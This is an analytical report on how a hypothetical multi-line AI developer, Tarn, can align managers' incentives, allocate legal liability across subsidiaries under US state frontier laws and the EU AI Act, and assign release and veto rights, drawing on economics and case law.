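Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, earn most of their money from advertising, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, built its business on rockets and satellite internet. In Shavell's model, their wealth should make them more careful than a small AI company. If a court could order such a parent to pay the $30 billion that Tarn can't pay, the filter would be worth $45 million a year to the parent, so it would buy the filter at $20 million. The parent's wealth doesn't have this effect if the law doesn't require the parent to pay, or if the parent can leave the liability with a poorer subsidiary.

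A large older business can also give the parent more to lose. Advertisers might leave a social network if its owner's AI model had helped someone attack a hospital. But the parent may want an AI model mainly to keep people using its search engine or social network, and could then favour an early launch even if the AI line would make little money from it. Both effects are plausible, and a company's sources of revenue don't show which one guides its decisions.

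### When the line is more cautious than its parent

A line ignores its sister lines' gains as well as their losses, so it can be more cautious than the parent. Suppose Small has an update ready, but its testers want three more months to test it. Releasing it now would raise the yearly incident risk by 0.1 percentage points and earn Small an extra $2 million. It would also earn General an extra $28 million, because apps that adopt the new Small send their hardest questions to General.

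| | Gain from early release | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $2 million | $3 million | −$1 million |
| All of Tarn | $30 million | $15 million | +$15 million |
| Everyone | $30 million | $45 million | −$15 million |

Small's manager would wait, but the parent would launch. Waiting is better for everyone combined, but Small's manager is right partly by luck, having ignored both General's gain and the harm to outsiders. If General stood to gain $50 million, early release would bring a total net benefit of $7 million, assuming the extra sales were real benefits and not customers taken from rivals. Small's manager would still wait, which would then be too cautious.

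Managers can also have personal reasons for such caution. A manager who would lose a career after an incident, but would get little credit for General's sales, has good reason to delay. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a related problem in which workers who own their equipment may use it too cautiously, or spend too much time looking after it, unless they have strong rewards for output.

The parent therefore shouldn't assume that a reluctant line is only protecting itself. It can ask the manager to estimate the harm to outsiders, which may be the strongest argument for delay and is missing from both Small's accounts and Tarn's. The parent should also be careful about paying lines for the sales they bring each other. If Tarn credited Small with General's $28 million but didn't charge it for the sister lines' losses, Small would gain $27 million from launching early and stop objecting.

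### Changing how managers are paid

The company could cut every manager's bonus after a severe incident anywhere in the company. This would give the head of Small a reason to care about General's safety, though a very weak one when incidents are rare.

Suppose Small's manager receives 1% of the line's profit as a bonus, typically $500,000 a year. A $10 million filter lowers that bonus by $100,000. If Tarn cancels the bonus after an incident, the filter saves the manager an expected $500 a year (0.1% of $500,000). The penalty would have to be $100 million to offset the $100,000 reduction, and hardly any manager could pay that, so Shavell's problem also arises inside the company.

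A company-wide penalty also punishes people for things they can't control. Small accounts for only about a tenth of Tarn's yearly risk, excluding shared failures, so if its manager lost the bonus, the cause would usually be another line's incident. Managers would want higher salaries to accept that uncertainty.

Deferred pay works better against harm that takes time to appear. A thief might steal Small's weights this year and misuse them three years later, after the manager has collected the bonus and left. If Tarn held back five years of bonuses, $2.5 million would be at stake, but the filter would still save the manager only $2,500 a year. Deferral makes it harder for managers to escape blame by leaving, but it still gives them little reason to give up sales this year to prevent a rare disaster.

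Tarn could instead link pay to more frequent events, such as late security repairs or failed classifier tests. This would give managers quicker feedback but also tempt them to hide failures, so people outside the line would have to do the measuring, as they do for Tarn's tiers.

Reducing the sales bonus may be the most effective change. If Small's manager had a fixed salary, the filter would cost the manager nothing, and even a $500 incentive would be a financial reason to accept it. Holmstrom and Milgrom make this argument for weak rewards when part of a job is hard to measure. Tarn would probably lose some sales, and the manager might still reject the filter for other reasons, such as pride in the line's growth.

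### Giving someone else the job of restraint

Banks have long experience of employees whose bonuses reward risks that others will pay for. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether strong risk managers restrain them. Their sample was the 72 publicly listed companies among the 100 largest American bank groups, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they built an index of how strong and independent risk management was, from six facts:

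- whether the group had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They compared the index with the group's tail risk the following year, meaning its average share price loss on the worst 5% of trading days. This loss averaged 4.7%. When the index was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between groups, tail risk was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the method. That would reduce a 4.7% loss to between about 4.4% and 4.1%. Groups with a stronger index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better profits during the crisis of 2007 and 2008.

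A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also hire a stronger risk officer, even if the officer doesn't cause the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each banking group with itself over time, which removes the effect of any fixed difference in culture, and ran further tests that suggest changing attitudes to risk can't explain the whole result. They still consider the two explanations very difficult to separate. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis didn't afterwards strengthen their controls more than other banks did, so a bad experience alone may not lead a company to give its risk officer more power.

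A chief risk officer's standing seems to matter more than the title. Only 40% of the groups had such an officer in 1994, and all did by 2008, the year of the crisis. Even in 2009, fewer than half had one among their five best-paid executives. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite a study in which mortgage lenders with relatively well-paid risk managers had fewer defaults.

The study is evidence that a strong risk officer can make business units consider the whole company's losses, which supports giving Tarn's safety work to a senior executive whose pay doesn't depend on any line's sales. But it measures losses to the banks' shareholders, so it doesn't show that such an officer protects outsiders whose losses the company won't pay for.

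### Charging a line for its sisters' losses

Tarn can also charge Small for the losses it is expected to cause its sister lines. Without the filter, the charge would be 0.2% of $12 billion, or $24 million a year. With the filter, it would be $12 million. The filter would therefore save Small $12 million in charges and $3 million of its own expected losses. This $15 million total equals the benefit to Tarn, so Small would buy the filter for $10 million without being ordered to. Small might also find a cheaper way to get the same reduction in risk, which is the main advantage of a charge over a rule.

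The charge works only if it falls when the line becomes safer. A fee of 3% of Small's revenue would also raise $24 million, but Small would owe it with or without the filter. The insurers in Shavell's model face the same problem. They can charge careful customers less if they can see how careful each customer is, but a fully insured customer whose care they can't see has no reason to be careful.

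Someone therefore has to estimate Small's risk each year, and Small's manager will argue for a low figure. If the estimated reduction in risk is three times too high, the filter is worth only $5 million to Tarn, and the charge will lead Small to overspend. If the estimate is three times too low, the filter is worth $45 million. With errors of that size, Tarn would do better to require the basic safeguards and use charges to encourage improvements beyond them.

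Internal charges can also include harm to outsiders, but the parent has no financial reason to add it. Adding it would lead Small to buy the filter for $20 million a year, which is $5 million more than the filter saves Tarn. A public-spirited board might accept that loss, but its competitors could avoid it.

Shavell considers several outside remedies. If the law required Tarn to insure outsiders against the full $30 billion, a fair premium would be $60 million a year without the filter and $30 million with it. That $30 million saving, added to Tarn's own $15 million benefit, would easily justify paying $20 million for the filter. But this works only if the premium depends on whether Tarn uses the filter, and insurers might struggle to judge the filter or refuse to cover such a large sum. A law could instead require developers to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause, though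 this would exclude some that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case.

A regulator could order Tarn to install the filter. This would work even if Tarn had little money, provided the regulator knew about the filter and could judge its value. But Tarn would still pay nothing for the remaining 0.1% risk, which would cost outsiders an expected $30 million a year, so it would have too little reason to stop offering Small where the model did more harm than good. Because each policy is incomplete on its own, Shavell suggests that a combination would probably work best.

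## Which company in the group is legally responsible

A regulator or court can act only against a particular company, and a large AI developer usually consists of several. One may employ the researchers, another may sell to European customers, and a third may own both. The parent therefore has to decide, for each model and each market, which company will file the reports, deal with the regulator and pay any fine.

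### OpenAI's two companies

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026, divides compliance between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier law. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code of Practice. Its directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". According to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the for-profit business when OpenAI restructured it.

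The Irish directors have a large responsibility but little visible power. OpenAI presents material changes in the framework to them, but they aren't on the list of people who may propose changes, and the framework includes no stated right for them to stop a training run or refuse a release. They may have such a right under an unpublished agreement. As directors of the company that offers the models in Europe, they could presumably refuse to offer one there. But they can't make researchers in California retrain a model, although under the Code a provider should manage a model's risks during training as well as after release.

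A contract between the companies could close much of this gap. It could entitle the Irish company to receive every test result, to hear of an incident within a day, and to hold a model back from the EU until the researchers answer its questions. Without the test results, its directors would be approving reports they couldn't check.

Other developers also use separate companies for Europe. Their customer terms are a weaker guide to which company is legally responsible, because the company that sells a service needn't be the provider under the AI Act. In 2025, Anthropic's European customers contracted with Anthropic Ireland, Limited, and its American customers with Anthropic, PBC. Google divided its customers between Google Ireland Limited and Google LLC. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model, named Meta Platforms Ireland Limited for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland,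 and Meta Platforms, Inc. for everyone else.

xAI is harder to place. In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into the use of posts on the social network X to train xAI's model Grok. It addressed the inquiry to X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs the network in Europe, because that company was responsible for the users' data. A group can therefore have one company that answers for a model's training data and another that answers for the model.

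### Who owes what under four laws

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, defined as a person or company that trained or began to train a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as closely modelled on the other two. The EU's AI Act instead applies to providers, and which company is the provider depends on who puts the model on the market.

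| Law | Who owes the duties | Largest fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Whoever trained the model, using more than 10^26 operations | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in New York | 1 January 2027 for registration, 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
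| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025 for duties, 2 August 2026 for fines |

The three American laws impose their heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only on large developers. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A laboratory with no sales is therefore large if its parent company's revenue exceeded that threshold. An investor would have to control the developer to be an affiliate, and many large shareholders don't, although Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*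 suggests that affiliates might include major investors.

Affiliates' revenue counts toward whether a developer is large, but counting it doesn't make the affiliates liable for the developer's violations or raise the fine. Tarn's four commercial lines earn $4.8 billion a year, so a $1 million fine would be about 0.02% of its revenue. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, New York's original law allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before an amendment brought them closer to California's.

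In the EU, 3% of Tarn's revenue would be $144 million. The fine could be much smaller if the Commission counted only the turnover of the subsidiary that sells the models. The AI Act refers to the provider's turnover, which could mean that of one company or the whole group. In competition cases, the EU's courts treat a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as a single undertaking, and presume that a parent controls a subsidiary it owns outright. The Commission could argue for the same treatment here, but a developer would have grounds to object because the AI Act's article on these fines refers to "providers" rather than undertakings.

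Some duties apply to the company as a whole and others to each model. In the three states, a large developer has one framework for all its frontier models but must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of severe risks from its internal use of frontier models. New York will require large developers to register, to renew the registration whenever a model changes owner and, if they are privately held, to list everyone who owns 5% or more. Illinois will go further and require a yearly outside audit, which must cover whether the developer has given the staff responsible for compliance enough authority.

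Suppose Tarn Inc., the parent, trains all five models in the United States, and Tarn Europe, an Irish subsidiary, sells them in the EU. If every model exceeds the computing limits, Tarn can match them to companies like this:

| Model | Responsible in the American states | Responsible in the EU | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, General and Small | Tarn Inc. | Tarn Europe | Tarn Inc. |
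| Open | Tarn Inc. | Tarn Europe | Tarn Inc. before publication; nobody can change every copy afterwards |
| Next | Tarn Inc. | Possibly nobody | Tarn Inc. |

Next has no clear European provider because Tarn hasn't put it on the market. The American laws cover it because they apply from training onward and include internal use. But if training Small took fewer than 10^26 operations, no company would have any duties for it under the three state laws, even though it has 200 million users. Tarn should still name a responsible company wherever the law leaves a gap, because its own policy sets duties for every model and an official who calls about an incident will need a contact.

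### When a parent pays for its subsidiary's harm

Fines go to governments rather than to the people a model has harmed. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for downstream harm. New York's act creates no right for victims to sue, and it lets a developer argue that somebody else was responsible. But both laws leave existing remedies in place, so victims can still sue under ordinary rules, such as negligence.

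If a subsidiary causes the harm, its parent normally loses no more than it invested. Courts make two main exceptions. They may "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding the separation between the companies, when the parent has abused that separation, for example to commit fraud. More often, victims try to show that the parent itself did something wrong.

The US Supreme Court explained the difference in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). CPC International, which later took the name Bestfoods, had owned a chemical company with a polluted plant in Michigan. The government wanted CPC to pay for the clean-up as an operator of the plant. The Court held that owning and supervising a subsidiary didn't make CPC an operator. A parent may watch a subsidiary's results, approve its budget and set general policies. It becomes directly liable if it runs the plant, which the Court took to mean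 managing work related to pollution or making decisions about environmental compliance. The case went back to a lower court partly because a CPC employee with no job at the subsidiary had played a prominent part in its environmental affairs.

The court in *Bestfoods* was interpreting an American pollution statute, so a court doesn't have to apply the same test to an AI model. A court that did would ask who managed the model's dangerous features rather than who owned the shares. A central safety team that trained Open's refusals and chose its release date would be in much the same position as the CPC employee.

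In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let about 1,800 Zambian villagers proceed with a suit against a British parent company over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The court held that a parent's duty depends on how far it took over, supervised or advised on the relevant operations. It added that a parent might owe a duty if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it didn't. Vedanta had published material claiming such supervision.

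In *Okpabi v. Shell* (2021), the UK Supreme Court allowed Nigerian communities to pursue a claim against Shell's parent company over oil spills from its subsidiary's pipelines. The court found that a lower court had been too quick to assume that group-wide safety policies couldn't give the parent a duty of care. It also took account of evidence that Shell organised its management by business and function, across company boundaries. AI developers often work this way too, with one evaluation team testing every model, whichever company in the group sells it.

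Both rulings decided only that the villagers and the communities had an arguable case, not that the parent was liable. They still matter to AI developers because the American laws require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. A parent that publishes a framework for all its model lines will find it hard to argue later that a subsidiary managed those risks alone.

### What directors have to watch

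Shareholders can also sue directors who ignore a serious risk. The main precedents come from Delaware, where many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so Delaware rulings don't bind courts hearing claims against its directors.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had made no real effort to monitor food safety, the most important risk for a company that makes only food. The board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing the subject and no rule that managers must report problems. Managers had received worrying inspection results that never appeared in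 the board's minutes. Blue Bell's compliance with basic food regulations was not enough, because it didn't show that the directors themselves were monitoring safety.

A Delaware court applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a problem for Boeing's reputation. The court refused to dismiss the main claim. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing.

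Severe misuse of a model is probably as central a risk for an AI developer as listeria is for an ice cream maker, though no court seems to have ruled on it. A board that heard only about the flagship might not meet the standard for oversight if the incident came from the Open line. Tarn's directors should therefore discuss every line's risks on a fixed schedule, and managers should have to tell them about a failed test within days, even for a line that earns little.

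These claims remain hard to win. Shareholders have to show that directors acted in bad faith, for instance by making no attempt to set up a reporting system or by knowingly ignoring warnings. Directors who monitor a risk but misjudge it are usually not liable. Any money recovered goes to the company, as it did at Boeing, so the duty gives directors a reason to pay attention but does not compensate the people who were hurt.

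A subsidiary's directors are a weak safeguard when the parent company neglects safety. In Delaware, the board of a wholly owned subsidiary that can pay its debts is expected to run it for the parent's benefit. If Tarn's top management wanted an early launch, the subsidiary's directors would have little legal ground for refusing unless the launch broke the law.

### Moving Open into a subsidiary

Suppose that Tarn Inc. trains a new version of Open, then transfers the weights, 12 employees and $20 million to a new subsidiary, Tarn Open LLC. The subsidiary publishes the weights worldwide under its own name and sells the support contracts. Tarn may have a legitimate reason for this, such as outside investors who want to own part of only the open-weight business, but the move also changes which company is legally responsible for the model.

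| Responsibility | After the move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for careless training or testing | Stays with Tarn Inc. | Tarn Inc. did that work |
| Existing support contracts | Stay until customers release Tarn Inc. | One side can't end its obligations by passing them on |
| Duties of the EU provider | Move to the subsidiary | It puts the model on the market under its own name |
| Transparency report in the American states | May disappear | The company that publishes the model didn't train it |
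| Protection for whistleblowers under California's frontier law | May disappear for staff who move | It binds frontier developers, and the subsidiary may not be one |
| Paying for harm from the subsidiary's own decisions | Moves, but only up to what the subsidiary has | The parent normally risks only its investment |

Read literally, the American laws might not require either company to publish a transparency report for Open. A frontier developer must publish the report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Tarn Inc. trained Open but gave it only to its own subsidiary, Tarn Open LLC, which may not count as a third party. Tarn Open LLC made the model available to the world, but it has trained no models, so it may not count as a frontier developer.

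Officials could challenge that reading. California's legislature told courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and New York's definition of a person includes a group acting in concert, which could describe Tarn Inc. and its subsidiary. The attorney general of either state might also argue that Tarn Inc. deployed Open through the subsidiary. These arguments are good, but Tarn could avoid the dispute by having Tarn Inc. publish the report.

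Deadlines for reporting incidents raise a similar problem. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. If a customer tells Tarn Open LLC about an incident on Monday and the subsidiary tells Tarn Inc. on Friday, the two companies may disagree about when the developer discovered it. The subsidiary should have to pass such reports to Tarn Inc. the same day.

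If Tarn Open LLC uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model itself, it becomes a frontier developer. It also counts as a large one because of Tarn's combined revenue, although its own sales are only $100 million. Its status is less clear if it only does light fine-tuning, because the laws count the original training run towards a model's total but define a developer by the computing power that the company used. Tarn Open LLC might release a fine-tuned version with weaker refusals and argue that it owed no report because it had added very little computing power.

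The largest loss is money for victims. Tarn earlier estimated Open's expected harm at $5 million a year, from a 0.5% chance of a $1 billion incident. If a court found only the subsidiary at fault, victims could recover at most the $20 million it has, so the expected payment would be $100,000 a year. Shavell's problem of the injurer who can't pay can therefore arise even inside a wealthy group. A European fine could leave victims with even less. Even if the Commission counted only the subsidiary's turnover, the limit would be €15 million, which could use up most of the subsidiary's money.

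Victims could ask a court to pierce the corporate veil, pointing to how little money Tarn Inc. had put in. That would help them, but American courts rarely pierce the veil for thin funding alone. They have a better chance if they can show that Tarn Inc. was itself careless, perhaps because its testers knew that fine-tuning would make Open dangerous and the company supplied the weights anyway.

Tarn can fix most of this by contract. Tarn Inc. could guarantee the subsidiary's debts to victims up to $1 billion, or the subsidiary could buy insurance. A fair premium for the $980 million that the subsidiary can't pay would be $4.9 million a year, about 5% of its revenue. An insurer would charge more than that, if it agreed to cover the risk. The guarantee would remove the main financial advantage of the move, so the parent's willingness to sign one would help show why it wants the subsidiary.

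### Does central control make the parent more liable?

Tarn's lawyers might advise its central safety team not to get involved with Tarn Open LLC. *Bestfoods* suggests that the parent would be fairly safe from liability if the team only issued general policies. But if the team ran Open's tests and decided what Open could publish, victims could argue that Tarn Inc. had managed the danger itself. The English cases suggest the same, so the lawyers' worry is reasonable.

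Control can also prevent the incident, however. Suppose that central control raises the chance that the parent must pay for an incident from 40% to 80%, but halves the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.25%. The parent's expected liability is the same either way:

- without central control: 0.5% × 40% × $1 billion = $2 million a year
- with central control: 0.25% × 80% × $1 billion = $2 million a year

Tarn Inc. also has to count losses to its other lines. If an incident at Open would cost those lines $2 billion in business, halving the risk reduces their expected losses by another $5 million a year. It also reduces the public's expected harm from $5 million to $2.5 million.

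The answer is different if central control reduces the risk only slightly. If it cut the risk only to 0.45%, the parent's expected liability would rise by $1.6 million a year and the other lines would save $1 million. The lawyers' advice would then be good for Tarn Inc. but bad for the public, because central control would leave the company $600,000 worse off, even before paying the safety team, and the public $500,000 better off.

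Companies seem to respond to this incentive. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Akey and Appel studied American industrial plants before and after *Bestfoods*. The ruling increased parents' legal protection in some parts of the country and changed it little or not at all in others. Where protection increased, subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% compared with those elsewhere. The rise seems to have come from lower spending on pollution prevention rather than higher production. AI incidents are much rarer than factory emissions, so the effect may not be the same size for AI, but the study shows that parents' legal protection can affect how carefully their subsidiaries work.

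Keeping its distance from a subsidiary would also protect an AI parent less than it protects the owner of a chemical plant. Tarn Inc. trained Open, so it can't avoid claims about the training by leaving the release to somebody else. Under *Vedanta*, it may also be liable if it fails to provide the supervision that its published framework promises. If it learned of a serious fault and left it to a subsidiary with 12 employees, its own shareholders could use that decision against its directors.

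Lawmakers could make a parent company liable for its subsidiary's frontier models whether or not it controls their safety, so that it could no longer limit its liability by staying out of safety decisions. Until they do, Tarn Inc. would be wiser to keep control of Open's final tests and the power to block its publication, and to buy insurance against the added liability that control brings.

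## Who may release, restrict or stop a model

Tarn Inc.'s power to block Open's publication is of little use until a particular person holds it. A decision right is the recognised authority to approve, restrict, delay or stop a model. A company with five lines should settle who holds each decision right well before a launch, because once a launch is at stake, everyone knows which choice would serve their own interests.

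### Four roles in the European Code

Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's Code of Practice separates four roles. A developer may arrange them to suit its structure, but under the Code, a developer that follows the arrangement below is presumed to comply. The last column shows how Tarn could fill the roles.

| Role | Task | Who holds it under the Code | At Tarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another independent body | The board's risk committee |
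| Ownership | Manages the risk from the models and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products | The head of products for the four commercial lines, the head of research for Next |
| Support and monitoring | Conducts risk assessments, helps the owners and checks their work | An executive who runs neither research nor products | The chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tells the board whether the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit, for example, with outside auditors where appropriate | The head of internal audit |

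The head of products is the risk owner, the executive who must keep a model's risk within the set limit and who answers for failure. This person holds the role because they can delay a launch, pay for a better filter or change what a model is allowed to do, while a risk officer can do none of these directly. The owner can delegate parts of the job, so the head of Small manages Small's risk from day to day.

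The Code doesn't explain why the executive who monitors risk may not also run research or products. Measure 8.3, on risk culture, comes closest when it suggests giving safety staff enough independence for "an unbiased assessment". Suppose Tarn's head of products also monitored risk, and an update to Small failed a test a week before launch. The same person would have to decide whether the test was fair and whether to miss the quarter's sales target.

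The bank study by Ellul and Yerramilli suggested that a title alone isn't enough. Even if the jobs are separate, the monitor isn't independent if the chief executive can cut the monitor's pay or dismiss them. Tarn should therefore require the board's risk committee to agree before anyone dismisses the chief risk officer.

### Three lines of defence

Banks have long divided risk work in a similar way, using a system called "three lines of defence", in which "lines" means layers of control, not model lines. The staff who lend or trade own the risks they take. Risk and compliance departments set limits and check on those staff. Internal auditors examine both groups and report to the board.

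Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). In his version, researchers and product developers own the risk, specialist risk and compliance staff monitor it, and internal auditors check the result. He argues that this could expose risks that nobody is covering and give the board a better view of management. The Code's ownership, monitoring and assurance roles closely match these layers, and the board oversees all three.

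Safety staff at an AI company don't all belong to one layer. An engineer who trains Open's refusals is doing the owner's work, even if their job title includes "safety". If the same engineer later sat on the panel that judged those refusals, Tarn would have no real monitoring. Tarn should therefore assign people to a layer by what they do for each model.

Layers can also make people careless, because each group may assume that another has checked. Tarn's teams made this mistake when each left the shared misuse classifier out of its risk estimate. A shared system needs its own named owner, and at Tarn that should be the head of products.

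### How developers decide

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, decide what the company may develop or deploy. Staff first draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then judge whether the assessment is adequate. After approving the report, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees.

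The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models. A stricter rule makes sense here because every company can use that argument to excuse itself. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether this argument plays "a major role". If the chief executive and the officer make that judgement, they can influence whether they need anyone else's approval.

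The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves individual decisions on models, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. The officer therefore both makes decisions and monitors compliance, and the policy doesn't bar the officer from running research as well. Anthropic limits this risk by letting staff report violations to an executive who isn't the officer's subordinate. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

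Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, but it cannot block or delay a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. A board committee can ask for information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

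The two companies also treat comparisons with competitors differently. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy would require a board vote if the comparison played a major role in the decision, but OpenAI's framework doesn't require one.

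Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, when a model reached an alert threshold, an internal council such as the AGI Safety Council would review and approve the plan for dealing with the risk. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a leadership team could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Neither framework explained in detail how the company would settle a disagreement between its reviewers and a product team, which makes these procedures harder for outsiders to check.

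Since August 2026, OpenAI has changed which steps need approval more than who gives it. In September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In November, it described its safety review before each new stage of a model's use, which covers decisions that a release procedure would miss. But the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the results, so it isn't clear which cases reach it. The 2025 procedure remains the published one while OpenAI rewrites the framework. Anthropic's current procedure took effect on 8 July.

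### A veto without information

A person with a veto can still have little influence. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a manager and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. Some projects are so bad that a manager who has learned nothing won't pick one at random. If only the subordinate has learned which projects are good, the manager accepts the subordinate's recommendation if their interests overlap enough.

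Suppose the manager has all the formal authority and learns enough to choose in 20% of cases, and the subordinate, independently, in 80%. The manager then makes the real choice 20% of the time, and the subordinate makes it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). In the other 16%, neither knows enough to choose.

Tarn's chief risk officer could be in the same position. Blocking every release that the central team doesn't fully understand would stop most of the business, so the officer would approve many releases based on assurances from the line's staff.

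The officer's position is worse than the manager's if the line hides bad news. Suppose that an update to Small has a serious fault. The chance that the officer learns of it before release is:

P(learns) = E + (1 − E) × e × r

Here E is the chance that central testers find the fault themselves, e is the chance that Small's testers find it, and r is the chance that Small passes the finding on. The formula assumes that the two teams search independently. With invented figures, it gives:

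| Arrangement | E | e | r | Officer learns of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small writes a summary for the officer | 10% | 80% | 25% | 28% |
| The same, but central testers find twice as many faults | 20% | 80% | 25% | 36% |
| The officer can read all of Small's test results | 10% | 80% | 100% | 82% |
| The officer can read them, but Small's testers search less | 10% | 50% | 100% | 55% |

If Small writes the summary, the officer's veto cannot stop 72% of serious faults, however firm the officer is. Giving the officer access to the results helps far more than doubling the success of central testing. Measure 8.2 of the Code is consistent with this result, because it lists access to information among the resources a company must give the people responsible for risk.

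The last row shows a drawback of access. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate puts less effort into learning when the manager is better informed, because the manager is more likely to overrule the subordinate's choice. Small's testers might likewise avoid tests whose results could delay a launch. Tarn can limit this by fixing a minimum set of tests in advance and having central staff run the most important ones.

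### Three ways to divide the decisions

Tarn could give the chief risk officer a veto over every release, let the people running each model line decide for themselves, or let them decide within limits that the parent sets.

The advantage of a veto over every release is that one person considers all five lines, and no team can avoid review by calling a major change routine. But Tarn releases 24 versions a year. If the officer's senior reviewers have 120 working days for these decisions, they can spend five days on each version, whether it is a new Frontier model or a minor correction to Small's spelling. Aghion and Tirole identify this kind of overload as one way real authority passes to subordinates. A full review can also delay an urgent security repair, which makes customers less safe.

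Each line's team knows its own models best and can act quickly. But if the teams decided alone, Small's team would still reject the $10 million filter, and one team could still weaken a safeguard that another relied on.

With central limits, the head of a line could approve an update only if:

- central testers have placed it in the same tier as the version it replaces
- it passes a comparison with a fully assessed version
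- it doesn't weaken a safeguard that any line relies on
- it brings no new group of users, tools or permissions
- Tarn can withdraw it.

If 16 of the 24 versions meet these conditions and reviewers spend one day checking each, they have 104 days left for the other eight, or 13 days each instead of five. Open never qualifies because it fails the last condition.

The weakness of this design is that someone has to judge whether an update is within the limits. A line that measured its own models could underestimate one by mistake, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach, or because a low score was convenient. Central testers must therefore do the measuring, and the chief risk officer should be able to stop even a routine update. With those two conditions, central limits are the best of the three designs for a company with as many releases as Tarn. A developer with two models and three releases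 a year could review every release.

### Tarn's decision table

In the table below, the chief risk officer can stop a model but never approves one. An officer who had approved a risky exception would later have to criticise their own decision. Failing to object could also embarrass the officer, but it would leave them with less to defend.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can stop it | Time |
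|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update within the limits | The product team | The head of the line | The chief risk officer | 5 working days to object |
| Model reaches a new tier | Central testers | The chief executive | The chief risk officer | 15 working days; the new tier's duties apply at once |
| Exception to a safeguard | The head of the line | The executive who owns the line's risk | The chief risk officer, or the head of any line that relies on the safeguard | 5 working days; the exception ends after 30 days |
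| Dispute between two lines | Either head | The chief executive | The chief risk officer | 3 working days; the safer setting applies meanwhile |
| Emergency withdrawal | Any employee | The duty safety officer | Nobody in advance | 15 minutes to decide; review within 24 hours |

If the chief risk officer stops a release, the chief executive can appeal to the board's risk committee, which has ten working days to rule. The developer cannot release the model until the committee rules. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive can release a model against the advisory group's advice, and the board would have to step in to reverse the decision.

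Each deadline also needs a default for when nobody answers. A routine update may go ahead if the officer hasn't objected after five days, so that a holiday doesn't delay a minor fix such as a spelling correction. In the next three rows, an unanswered request counts as refused, which gives the team responsible for a model line a reason to send complete information early.

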